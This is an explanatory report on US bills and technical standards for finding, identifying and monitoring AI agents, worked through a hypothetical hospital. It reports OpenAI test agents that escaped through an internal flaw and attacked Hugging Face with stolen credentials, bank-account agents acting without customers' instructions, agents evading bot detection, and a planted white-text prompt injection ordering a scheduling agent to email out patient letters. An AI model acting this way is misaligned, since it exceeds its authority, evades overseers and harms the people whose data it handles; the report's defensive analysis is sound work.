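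Gottheimer proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act in response to a wave of attacks on water utilities. According to *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026), hackers attacked about thirty water systems in Minnesota within 48 hours in late July, then others across the country. In two New Jersey towns, staff had to turn valves and run pumps by hand. Investigators have pointed to groups affiliated with Iran. Gottheimer's office does not claim that AI agents carried out the attacks.

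The bill would have CISA give infrastructure operators technical help and free access to the most capable AI models so they could find and repair weaknesses before an attacker used them. Starks (2026) reports in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* that applying would be voluntary and that small, rural, non-profit and publicly owned operators would have priority. The bill authorises $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money in separate spending legislation.

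If CISA divided the money equally among the country's roughly 150,000 public water systems and gave nothing to hospitals or power companies, each system would get less than $700 for the whole period. If CISA chose 1,000 operators instead, each could receive $100,000 worth of help, which might pay for a serious inspection and some repairs.

Few utilities are likely to need the most advanced AI, either. Gottheimer says the attackers found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet and logged in. His office cites a CISA finding that more than one in ten water systems has a critical vulnerability, and that over 80% of those vulnerabilities involve software flaws discovered before 2017. Ordinary scanning tools can find many flaws that old. Small utilities are more likely to lack someone to fix the flaws than a way to find them, so the technical help could be more useful than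 the models. CISA may struggle to provide that help because it has lost almost a third of its workforce, according to Gottheimer's office.

If the hospital had joined the programme earlier, it might have closed the gap the intruder used, but on the Saturday night it would still need someone to call. Gottheimer announced a companion bill, the Securing Our Critical Infrastructure Act, that would create a rapid-response service at CISA with a single point of contact. This service would be the most immediate help in any of these bills, but it is for small and medium-sized water and electric utilities, so the hospital could not rely on it.

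Warner's *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require CISA to update the security plans for 16 sectors, including healthcare, energy and water, and to revise them at least every two years. The bill gives CISA a year for the first update, although Warner's office announced a nine-month deadline. The plans would have to cover AI-driven intrusions into operators' networks and sabotage of the AI systems that operators use, including tampering with training data or software libraries. The bill does not specifically mention unauthorised agents that employees bring in without meaning harm.

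The bill would impose duties only on government. Operators would not have to follow the plans, and the bill sets no penalties. A 2024 presidential memorandum already calls for updates every two years, but according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country’s Cybersecurity Plans* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), agencies have often fallen years behind, and some plans are more than a decade old. A law would be harder to neglect than a memorandum, and CISA would have to send each plan to Congress. But the bill includes no extra money or staff, and the hospital would at best have a newer plan to consult.

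### Making developers and operators liable

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, have introduced a bill that would instead make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley told Roll Call that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. These descriptions mention no duty to monitor agents, but a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to monitor them.

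Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Hugging Face could point to the June alert that did not lead OpenAI to stop its test. Most victims would start with much less evidence, because the records of what a developer knew are in the developer's own files. At Hawley's hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, so that victims would not have to prove fault. Developers could object that this would make them pay for harm caused by customers who misuse a model, even if the developers had taken reasonable precautions. Hawley's separate rule for users deals with that objection better but makes the victim's case harder. Under either rule, the hospital would have to find out whose agent attacked it before it could sue.

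The same question has come up at the state level. The news site Forkast describes a proposal, apparently in Florida, that would base liability on who had practical control of an AI system, so that developers could not easily pass responsibility to users. That test could work for cases where an agent is hijacked, because the operator did not intend the harm but may have been the only one able to limit the agent's access.

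The table compares the federal bills. Its details on the AI AGENT Act come from the June draft.

| Bill | Who must act | Against which agents | Power | Penalty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, CISA, federal agencies and their contractors | Agents on an organisation's systems | Standards for finding, monitoring and cutting off agents | No fines in the sponsors' summary | Introduced in the House, 9 September |
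| AI Kill Switch Act | Largest AI developers | Costly models involved in a covered incident outside testing | Shutdown abilities, which Homeland Security can order them to use | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| AI AGENT Act | Agent providers and large platforms | Agents acting for consumers on those platforms | Registration, withdrawal of consent, refusal of access | Removal from the register; FTC fines counted per affected user | In the Senate Commerce Committee since 21 July |
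| AI Cyber Defense Act | CISA; operators may apply | No particular agents; aimed at security weaknesses | Free AI models and technical help | None reported | Introduced in the House, 21 September |
| Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act | CISA, with other agencies | AI used to attack infrastructure, and sabotage of operators' AI | Updated sector plans | None | Introduced in the Senate, 10 June |
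| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Agents that hack | Lawsuits and prosecution | Damages and criminal penalties | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October |

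## How can an organisation find the AI agents on its systems?

Most of the powers in these bills are useless until someone notices an agent. Agent discovery means identifying, listing and verifying the agents that run in a system, communicate with it or seek access to it. No single record shows them all, so security staff have to build the list from several incomplete sources.

### Four agents in one hospital

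Suppose the hospital has four agents but knows about only one, the approved scheduling agent. That agent runs on its supplier's computers and reads referral letters through its own account. A contractor who builds reporting tools uses a coding agent on her own laptop, and the agent runs commands on a hospital server through her remote connection. The supplier of the billing software has released an update with an assistant that drafts letters to insurers. The assistant runs on that supplier's computers and uses the billing program's existing permissions. A nurse has installed a browser extension on a ward computer, and the extension fills in discharge forms under his login.

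The most direct method is to look at the programs running on each computer. A security program called an endpoint sensor lists the computer's programs, browser extensions and configuration files. Microsoft (2026) first searched Windows machines for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and planned to add coding agents such as Claude Code. According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, the sensor also finds MCP servers, which are programs that connect many agents to files and databases.

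A sensor could find the nurse's extension if it recognises the product. It would miss the two agents on suppliers' computers and the coding agent on the contractor's laptop, where the hospital has no sensor. Microsoft's version lists the agents it finds but raises no alerts about them. In June it was still in preview and required a paid licence for each user, according to *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026).

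An organisation can find some agents through its sign-in records, without installing software on its computers. When an employee connects an assistant to a mailbox, the sign-in service usually asks them to approve a set of permissions and records which application received them. An administrator can list these grants in minutes, though only for applications that use the organisation's central sign-in. The list would include the sales manager's assistant from the earlier example, unless she gave it her password. It would miss the nurse's extension, which works in a session he has already opened, so the records contain only his own sign-in.

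Staff can also check what uses each of the service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. This would reveal the scheduling agent, but it requires a complete list of accounts and a person responsible for each. An account also looks much the same whether an AI agent or a simple script uses it, and several programs may share one.

Network records show which computers contact AI providers. Programs normally look up a provider in the domain name system before connecting, and the hospital can log these look-ups if its computers use its own look-up service. The log would show the ward computer contacting an AI company even if the sensor did not recognise the extension. It would not distinguish the agent from a nurse using a chatbot. It also would not show the suppliers' agents, whose look-ups happen elsewhere, or the contractor's agent if her laptop sends only hospital traffic through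 the remote connection.

The billing assistant is easiest to find on the billing software's administration page, where suppliers often list AI features and let customers switch them off. The hospital needs an administrator's login and someone to check the page, and it has to trust the supplier to list everything. A hospital with 200 products would have 200 pages to check, and an update could make any of them out of date the next day.

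The last source is a register, in which agents enter themselves or the people who run them enter them. A register can hold details that no scan would find, such as an agent's purpose. Microsoft's inventory includes agents built on its own platforms and some others, and Microsoft has begun importing lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds. An agent that nobody registers stays hidden unless the hospital's systems refuse unregistered agents, and they can refuse only what they recognise as an agent. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has concentrated on this cooperative approach, with work on open protocols and on agent identity and authentication. That work will do little to expose an agent whose operator does not take part.

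| Method | Scheduling agent | Contractor's coding agent | Billing assistant | Nurse's browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs on computers | No | No | No | Yes, if the sensor recognises it |
| Sign-in records and grants | Yes | Shows only the contractor | No | Shows only the nurse |
| Service accounts | Yes | No | Shows only the billing program | No |
| AI traffic and look-ups | No | No | No | Shows AI use, not an agent |
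| Administration pages | Yes | No | Yes, if the supplier lists it | No |
| Register | Yes | Only if she declares it | Only if the supplier declares it | Only if he declares it |

None of the methods finds the coding agent unless the contractor declares it. Yet this agent can run commands on a hospital server and may be the most dangerous of the four. The simplest remedy is for the hospital to require contractors to use its laptops, where its sensor would have a chance of detecting the agent. Contracts could also require them to declare their agents, which is one reason the purchasing terms in the Stop Rogue AI Act could matter more than its technical standards.

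Combining records helps an organisation find the nurse's agent. The look-up log shows when the ward computer contacted the AI company, and the sign-in record shows that the nurse was signed in at the time. If his account also completes long forms in a few seconds each time the computer contacts the company, an agent is the likely explanation.

### What an inventory entry would contain

An inventory is more useful if it tells staff what to do about an agent as well as that it exists. An entry for the scheduling agent might look like this:

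| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reads referral letters and books appointments |
| Responsible person | Outpatient manager |
| Operator | Supplier of the scheduling software |
| Model | Developer's name and model version |
| Where it runs | Supplier's computers |
| Account | One service account that nothing else uses |
| Can reach | Referral letters and clinic calendars |
| May do | Book appointments, but not cancel them |
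| May start other agents | No |
| Approval | Date approved and date of next review |
| Last seen | Time of latest sign-in, and the record that shows it |
| How to cut it off | Disable the account, then call the supplier |

Software can fill in some of this. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Microsoft planned to link each agent on a Windows machine to its device, its MCP servers, the identities it uses and the cloud resources it can reach. But a person has to supply each agent's purpose, its limits and the name of whoever is responsible for it, and many organisations have not done so. In a survey of organisations that use agents, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security association, found that only 15% could name a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents.

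### How many agents go unnoticed

Surveys suggest that unapproved agents are common, but the main surveys come from companies that sell ways of finding or controlling them. The most quoted figure, that 82% of organisations have unknown agents, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

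The 82% is the share of respondents who had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. That is weaker than the headline, because they may have since removed the agents they found. It also means that discovery sometimes works. About half of respondents (51%) said such agents emerged in internal automation or scripting, and 40% named purchased online software with built-in automation. The hospital should therefore search its own scripts as well as its suppliers' products.

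In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Many of them must also have found an agent they had missed, since the share who were confident and the share who had found one add up to well over 100%. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey by Okta, which sells sign-in services, only 47% of security chiefs were confident they could identify every agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, which the security firm Zenity backed, found that 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. They could count only the agents they had found, so the true number could be far higher.

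The figures on accounts are more useful because respondents can check which accounts their agents use. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under people's identities. The survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for it. Even if the figures are somewhat high, a large minority of organisations have agents that they cannot tell apart from staff or other programs in sign-in records.

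### Recognising an agent by how it behaves

If an agent uses a person's account, the remaining evidence is in how it carries out tasks. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven browser agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 visits in total, doing the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the visits and had it sort the rest by who or what had made them.

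Using only typing, scrolling and mouse movements, the program scored 0.9994 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers travelled across the screen. Some agents pasted whole answers, and those that typed left only milliseconds between letters. The score was lower, at 0.82, when the program used only browser traits such as screen size and fonts, partly because three of the agents looked identical on the same Mac.

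The near-perfect score depends on testing the program on tasks it was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised the score above 0.93, but the agents ran on the same few machines in training and testing, so the program may partly have been recognising the machines. The program was also not designed to identify agents it had not been trained on, the agents that would worry a hospital most.

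In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested what a website can learn about visitors before they have done much. They collected 1,383 visits from six AI agents, older kinds of bot and people using ordinary browsers. Their program identified the kind of visitor correctly 60% of the time from internet addresses alone, and 45% of the time from only the opening message of the encrypted connection, which reveals the visitor's encryption settings. Combining the two raised accuracy to 81%, and adding browser traits raised it to 99%.

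Agents on rented cloud computers were the easiest to identify. Agents on a user's own machine were much harder, because they shared the user's internet address and often the same encryption settings. The nurse's extension is one of these, so the hospital would need the browser traits to identify it. The 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because all the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, while a hospital has hundreds of computers and many kinds of user. Someone who dictates notes or moves around a form by keyboard might look more like an agent than the students did.

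Most of the agents in these tests did little to hide. When Fayolle and colleagues switched on an agent's "stealth" mode, it often became easier to spot, because the altered settings contradicted one another. Better disguises are likely, though, and a programmer could add realistic mouse movements fairly easily. Existing defences already do badly. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang's group tested, and that one probably identified itself. In the tests by Fayolle's group, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, running a model now more than a year old, got past every defence.

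The hospital would also have to put the measuring code on the page the agent visits. It could do that on its own patient website, but it would need the supplier's help for records software it had bought. Even then, the program in Wang's study needed about a minute to reach its best performance, and up to three minutes without browser traits, and an agent can copy many records in that time.

### Agents in bank accounts

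Banks have this problem on a far larger scale. In *Scoop*, an October article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually a customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents seemed to take actions the customer had not asked for, and some contacted call centres. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had gone rogue and got into the account.

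The report relies largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. That is consistent with the report's main point, since a bank that cannot identify rogue agents might not know they were there. Speakers at a banking conference in June had already warned that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds raised the banks' concerns in a letter urging the White House's AI task force to set security standards for agents (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

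Better recognition of agents would only partly help. Suppose a bank has a million sign-ins a day, agents make 1% of them, and a test correctly classifies 99% of both agent and human sign-ins. It would flag 9,900 of the 10,000 agent sign-ins, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 human ones. If the bank blocked every flagged sign-in, half of those blocked would belong to human customers.

Even a perfect test would not show whose instructions an agent was following. The same product may type and scroll identically whether it is paying its owner's bill or sending money to a thief. Several banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, have therefore restricted outside agents. Most are allowing or moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account without moving money. Banks already give budgeting apps such access. Read-only access would make well-behaved agents easier to list, because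 they would no longer need the customer's password. The bank would still have to look for agents that kept using passwords.

### Why "all AI agents" is hard to achieve

Even if the hospital used every method, it could not be sure its inventory of agents was complete. Aside from any problems with how the law defines an agent, four kinds of activity would be hard to detect.

Some agents run for only seconds. If the hospital scans its computers every 15 minutes, an agent that runs for 20 seconds has about a 2% chance of being there during a scan. On computers with a sensor, the hospital can avoid missing these agents by recording each program as it starts. But most of the entries would then describe agents that had already stopped, so staff would need to separate them from the agents still running.

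Agents can also start other agents. A coding agent might divide a job among ten copies that all use the contractor's account, and on the hospital's server they would look like one user working unusually fast. For ordinary use, a sensible compromise is that the organisation could keep one lasting entry for the parent agent, limit how many others it may start, and log each one. This works only if the software that starts the agents passes on the parent's identity, and a hostile operator would have no reason to use such software.

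A model that runs on the user's computer sends nothing to an AI provider, so the look-up log has no record of it. Microsoft warns that agents installed on company machines can read files and execute code without using the cloud services that the company manages. A sensor could look for large model files or heavy use of the graphics processor, but a radiology department has innocent reasons for both. On a computer without a sensor, the hospital would have very little evidence of the agent.

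Encryption hides the content of most network traffic. The hospital can usually see which address a computer contacted, when, and how much data it sent, but not whether the data was a question to a chatbot or an agent's next instruction. The address may reveal little if the model runs on a cloud service that the hospital also uses for other things. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) cites research in which classifiers used encrypted traffic to identify the websites people visited with over 98% accuracy, and other work showing that specialised agents leave distinct traffic patterns. That makes detection possible in principle, but an agent the classifier wasn't trained on may not match any known pattern.

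The hospital could instead decrypt the traffic by installing its own certificate on each computer and routing connections through an inspection system. This would show the agent's requests, but it would also gather passwords and patient records in one place, which would be an attractive target for intruders. This method would not work on the contractor's laptop unless she agreed to install the certificate.

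Nobody can count the agents that a search has missed, so NIST could ask organisations to measure how well they search by planting test agents. The hospital's security team could plant 20 harmless agents of different kinds, including short-lived ones and some that use a volunteer's login, without telling the staff who keep the inventory. If the staff found 17, the hospital could estimate that it detects roughly 85% of agents like those. The estimate would be uncertain because the sample is small, and a search that detects only 70% of such agents would still find 17 or more about one time in ten. Repeating the test each quarter would improve the estimate, and the staff could use the three missed agents to decide where to look next.

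## How can an agent's maker and operator be verified?

The hospital's inventory lists the supplier as the operator of its scheduling agent, but the hospital still needs to check that a request comes from that supplier. Programs usually identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a User-Agent header, but an operator can put any text in it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that allegedly broke the rules for this header, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Internet addresses are harder to fake, but many companies rent theirs from the same few cloud providers. Digital signatures are much better evidence of who sent a request.

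### Keys, signatures and certificates

The supplier generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software signs each message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A toy version of RSA, one of the methods in use, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The supplier's software reduces its message to a short number called a hash, say 4. It raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The hospital raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the message it received. If someone had changed the message so that its hash was 5, the check would have failed. To work out the private key, a forger would have to split 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy, but real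 keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no known method can split in a reasonable time.

The check proves that the sender had the private key, but not who the sender is. To identify the sender, the hospital needs a certificate, a statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name or company. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the statement. The hospital's computers hold a list of the authorities they trust and those authorities' public keys. The computers check the authority's signature, the expiry date and whether the name on the certificate is the one they expected.

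How much a certificate proves depends on what the issuing authority checked. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster can register a domain name that resembles the supplier's and get a genuine certificate for it, because the most common type proves only that the holder controls the domain. Authorities also offer certificates that require a check of the organisation itself, but automated services rarely use them.

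### One signed request, step by step

Suppose the scheduling agent asks the hospital's records server for a referral letter. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how the agent could sign its request. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

The program that runs the agent adds three items to the request. The first is the web address where the supplier publishes its public keys. The second lists the signing details, including a fingerprint of the key and the times when the signature was created and expires. The third is the signature. The server checks the times and uses the fingerprint to find the key in its stored copy of the supplier's list. If it has no recent copy, it first fetches the list over an encrypted connection, using the website's ordinary certificate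 to confirm that it has reached the supplier's domain. It then checks the signature with the key.

A valid signature shows only that someone with one of the supplier's keys signed the request. As Meunier and Major point out, the agent may still be harmful or the request unauthorised. The hospital has to learn from its contract which domain belongs to the supplier and what the supplier may do.

A separate credential proves that someone delegated the task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends OAuth, the standard commonly used to let an app access your calendar. The outpatient manager signs in to the hospital's sign-in service and approves a list of permissions. The service issues a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its identity. The token identifies the agent, the manager, the system it is for and what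 it allows. The sign-in service signs the token, so the records server can tell if anyone has altered it. The server also checks that the token has not expired, is meant for this server and covers referral letters.

A firm can delegate too, using a token that identifies its system instead of a person. Under ANS, a company that uses someone else's platform can also sign a statement authorising the platform to register an agent on the company's behalf.

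A forger would have to defeat both the signature and the token:

| What the forger does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Gives the supplier's address but signs with another key | Fails, because the key is not on the supplier's list |
| Copies the fingerprint of the supplier's real key | Fails, because the signature does not match that key |
| Publishes keys under a look-alike domain and signs with them | The signature passes, but the hospital has given that domain no permissions |
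| Adds permissions to a genuine token | Fails, because the sign-in service's signature no longer matches |
| Copies a whole signed request, with its token | May pass until the signature or token expires |
| Steals the supplier's private key | The signature passes, but the forger still needs a valid token |

A copied signature can work on a different request because the minimum signature covers little more than the name of the receiving website. Someone who obtained a signed request to read a letter could reuse its signature on a request to book an appointment. Encryption normally hides requests from outsiders, so the thief would need access to a machine or log that holds one. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and they let agents also sign the type of request, the exact page and a hash of the contents. The hospital should require all three and make signatures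 expire within a few minutes, because an intruder could copy many records in a day.

Even a genuine token proves only that the manager approved certain permissions, not that she wanted every action the agent takes with them. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how a task in ordinary language becomes a list of permissions. For risky actions, they suggest CIBA, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains sign-in standards. CIBA can send a notification to a person's phone and wait for approval. A bank could use it to ask a customer about a transfer, which would help banks tell whether customers had authorised an agent's actions. But Kasselman and colleagues warn that CIBA is a poor fit when approval is needed partway through a task, as it often will be with agents.

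### The domain name system as a directory of agents

Gottheimer's June amendment preferred open standards built on the domain name system. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called DNS-AID. An agent's supplier would create a name for it, such as scheduling.supplier.example, and publish a record under that name with the agent's internet address, the protocol it uses and a link to a description of what it can do. The record could include a hash of the description, so that other programs could detect changes to it. Another record could hold a fingerprint of the agent's certificate. The supplier would sign these records using DNSSEC, which lets anyone check that a record came from whoever controls the domain.

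ANS adds a check by an outside body called a registration authority. The authority makes the supplier prove that it controls the domain, for example by publishing a code there. It then arranges a certificate for the agent's name and version and enters the registration in a public log. Altering or removing an entry leaves mathematical evidence. Before wiring $50,000, a payment agent could check the certificate, the domain records and the log. An agent that is only requesting a price list might check just the certificate.

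These systems are much better at identifying an agent's operator than its maker. In ANS, the recorded provider is whoever controls the domain, which may not be the company that wrote the software. The supplier can attach evidence about the software, such as a list of its components, but the hospital has to decide whether to believe it.

ANS also requires a new registration for every change to an agent's software. The log shows the version the supplier declared, which may not be the one running. A dishonest supplier could replace the model behind its agent without registering the change and keep its valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of which code is running to future work, possibly with special hardware. Kasselman and colleagues suggest checking an agent's software and its origin before issuing each short-lived credential. That would come closer to proving what is running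 if the hospital trusted whoever did the checking. The Stop Rogue AI Act calls for verification of both who built each agent and who operates it, and NIST would find it much harder to write a standard for verifying the builder than the operator.

Supporters of domain-based standards also use "discovery" differently from people trying to find hidden agents. In DNS-AID, it means looking up agents that an organisation has chosen to advertise. This would help the hospital reach the supplier's agent, but it would not reveal the nurse's browser extension or the contractor's coding agent. If DNS-AID were adopted, NIST would still need other methods to meet the bill's requirement for an inventory of all agents.

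Engineers disagree about how much the domain name system should do. At a July meeting of the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla called the question of whether to use it "comically premature", according to the minutes. He argued that finding agents across the whole internet is a different problem from finding them within one organisation, and that only the second is plausible. Others wanted the group to deal with trust before discovery, since some of the agents people found would be malicious.

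According to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), a working group the IETF approved in October will consider the domain name system but will not initially work on managing agents' identities or evaluating trust. NIST therefore cannot rely on the group for the identity standard the bill requires.

### Competing standards

A platform registry is simpler than a domain-based one. Agents on a single platform typically depend on that platform to find and connect to one another, according to *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026), a rival proposal from the domain registry company Verisign. The platform can also see who created each agent and can switch the agent off. But the hospital buys from many suppliers, so it would have to deal with a separate registry for each platform they use.

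| Approach | Who vouches for the agent | Between companies | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Whoever controls the address with the keys | Yes, without prior contact | IETF working group draft; earlier versions in use |
| DNS-AID | Owner of the domain | Yes | Draft, with open-source software to try it |
| ANS | Registration authority | Yes | Draft from outside the working groups; GoDaddy runs a live registry |
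| Platform registry | The platform | Usually only on that platform | In commercial use |
| OAuth delegation | An organisation's sign-in service | Yes, if the sign-in services trust each other | OAuth in wide use; guidance for agents still a draft |

None of the drafts is a finished standard. The one by Kasselman and colleagues has made some progress, since an IETF working group adopted it by September and replaced it with its own draft. DNS-AID has reference software that developers can download, which shows that the idea can work but not that many organisations use it. ANS has gone further commercially. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes a public registry of agents. MuleSoft sells software for connecting business systems, and its *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* explains how customers can register their agents from its platform.

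NIST has its own project on identity and authorisation for agents and took comments on a concept paper until 2 April. According to National Law Review, the paper covers how to authenticate agents, limit their permissions, record their activity and withdraw their access. It also examines whether existing sign-in standards such as OAuth suit agents that run continuously and use several systems in sequence. Starting with these standards is sensible because most organisations already have a sign-in service and know which suppliers they deal with. Domain-based identity is more useful when an agent comes from an unfamiliar company.

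The hospital could combine the two by using the supplier's domain to check whose agent sent a request, then using an OAuth token to check what the agent may do.

Open standards would most help organisations with many suppliers. A hospital with 200 software products could check every supplier's agents in the same way and change suppliers without replacing its security system. Kasselman and colleagues warn that isolated projects could produce incompatible systems and repeat work already done for existing standards. CircleID's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* adds that domain names are unique, stable and neutral, and that people have used them as identifiers for more than three decades.

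The ANS and DNS-AID drafts have lead authors from GoDaddy and Infoblox respectively, the two domain name companies that support the bill. The companies have a financial interest, but it is easy to exaggerate because a customer can name any number of agents under a domain it already owns. GoDaddy and Infoblox could earn more from running registries and managing records. In *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*, GoDaddy announced that it would offer an implementation of ANS to the non-profit, which could reduce GoDaddy's control over the software. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has authors from the sign-in companies Okta and Ping Identity, which would also benefit if agents used the kind of service they sell.

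### Known agents can still do harm

A verified agent can delete the wrong records as easily as an anonymous one. Courtney and colleagues accept this and leave audits and measures of behaviour to other organisations. Knowing the operator still helps the hospital, which can then call the company responsible, claim compensation and refuse its agents in future.

A way to verify who made and operated an agent would have helped Hugging Face in July, when nobody knew for a week whose agents had attacked it. The software around a model can sign requests without relying on the model to do so, so OpenAI could in principle have made its test agents traceable. But these agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service, and they might have bypassed the signing software too.

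They also used stolen credentials, which work on any system that treats whoever holds a password or token as its owner. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, which often stay valid for a long time and contain no proof of who is using them. They recommend credentials that expire quickly and only work with a private key, preferably one stored in hardware that makes it hard to copy. A thief who finds such a credential in a public dataset cannot use it without the key. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine may still be able to make it sign requests. Withdrawing a stolen key may also be slow, because other sites keep copies of the supplier's published list of keys.

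An attacker can use prompt injection without stealing anything. Kasselman and colleagues propose keeping credentials out of the model's reach so that planted text cannot make the model reveal them. The text could still cause the model to request a harmful action, and the surrounding program would sign that request as usual. The hospital's best protection is to limit the token's permissions. If the scheduling agent can only read letters and book appointments, a planted instruction cannot make it open billing records.

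### Turning away unidentified agents

A criminal is unlikely to register an agent under a real name. Supporters of registration can reply that this doesn't matter if systems refuse every agent without a valid identity. That would work well for the hospital's records server, where every legitimate program has an account. The hospital could require a signature from every program, including simple scripts, so it wouldn't have to decide which ones are AI agents.

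Signature checks would work badly on the hospital's public website. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether the sender is trying to hide. Refusing unsigned requests would shut out nearly all the hospital's patients, but accepting them would let a hostile agent pose as a patient using an ordinary browser. The website could let anyone read its pages and require a patient's login for private records, but an agent with a stolen login could still get in.

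Gottheimer wants every agent to have a kind of driver's licence, but his bill's sponsors do not say who would issue it. Warner's register would cover only consumers' agents on large platforms.

ANS offers a private alternative in which any organisation could run a registration authority. Private companies already issue web certificates in a similar way, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. But a registration authority checks that a company controls a domain name and doesn't check whether its agent is safe, so a careless company could register a dangerous agent in minutes.

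The issuer could also be dishonest or suffer a break-in. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company might run both the registration authority and the log meant to expose false registrations. They propose publishing the log's fingerprints on an independent ledger, or having a different company run the log. NIST could require that separation for agents that handle money or medical records.

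### Privacy and small developers

Identification makes it easier to track what an agent does, and sometimes what its user does. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signatures reduce anonymity, and they advise using keys that represent a company or role instead of a person. This protects customers of a large service, whose requests would all come under the company's name. It helps less when someone runs a personal agent under their own domain, because websites could compare records and link all of its visits.

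Domain look-ups can also reveal a user's interests. If a patient's agent looks up the booking agent of an addiction clinic, the company that handles the look-up can see the clinic's name, as it can when people browse the web. Mozley and colleagues recommend encrypting look-ups, which hides them from others on the network but not from that company. OAuth tokens may contain the user's identity, so Kasselman and colleagues recommend including only the information the receiving system needs.

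Small developers would also have more work. At the IETF's July meeting, Steven Mih pointed out that many people who build agents have no domain name and asked the group not to leave them out. Under ANS, someone who fixed one line of code would have to generate a key, request a certificate, pass another domain check, install the certificate and update the domain records. Courtney and colleagues propose software that does all this with a single command, although the developer would still depend on a registration authority each time.

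Signatures could help some of these developers, because the key pair needed to sign costs almost nothing. Meunier and Major note that companies now often identify their agents by publishing lists of internet addresses, and that buying dedicated addresses is expensive and requires specialist knowledge. The greater danger for small developers is that large websites might admit only agents from well-known companies. NIST could discourage this by recommending a simple domain signature for low-risk tasks, such as reading public pages, and checks on the organisation itself only for agents that spend money or handle private records.

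## How can harmful behaviour be noticed and recorded?

The hospital can use the scheduling agent's signature and token to check who runs it and what it may open, but not whether it is using that access properly. Checking that requires the real-time monitoring and logs that the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards would cover.

### What the hospital would watch

Suppose someone sends the hospital a referral letter with a line of white text telling the agent to email the last 500 letters to an outside address. The hospital could catch this at several points.

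A filter can check the letter before the agent reads it. The filter is usually a small AI model trained on examples of planted instructions. It scores the text, and the hospital's software holds back any letter that scores above a chosen limit. But honest letters also contain instructions, such as "Please arrange a scan and send the results to Dr Ahmed". A filter strict enough to catch a planted instruction that sounds like a doctor's request would also hold back some of these letters and delay real patients' care.

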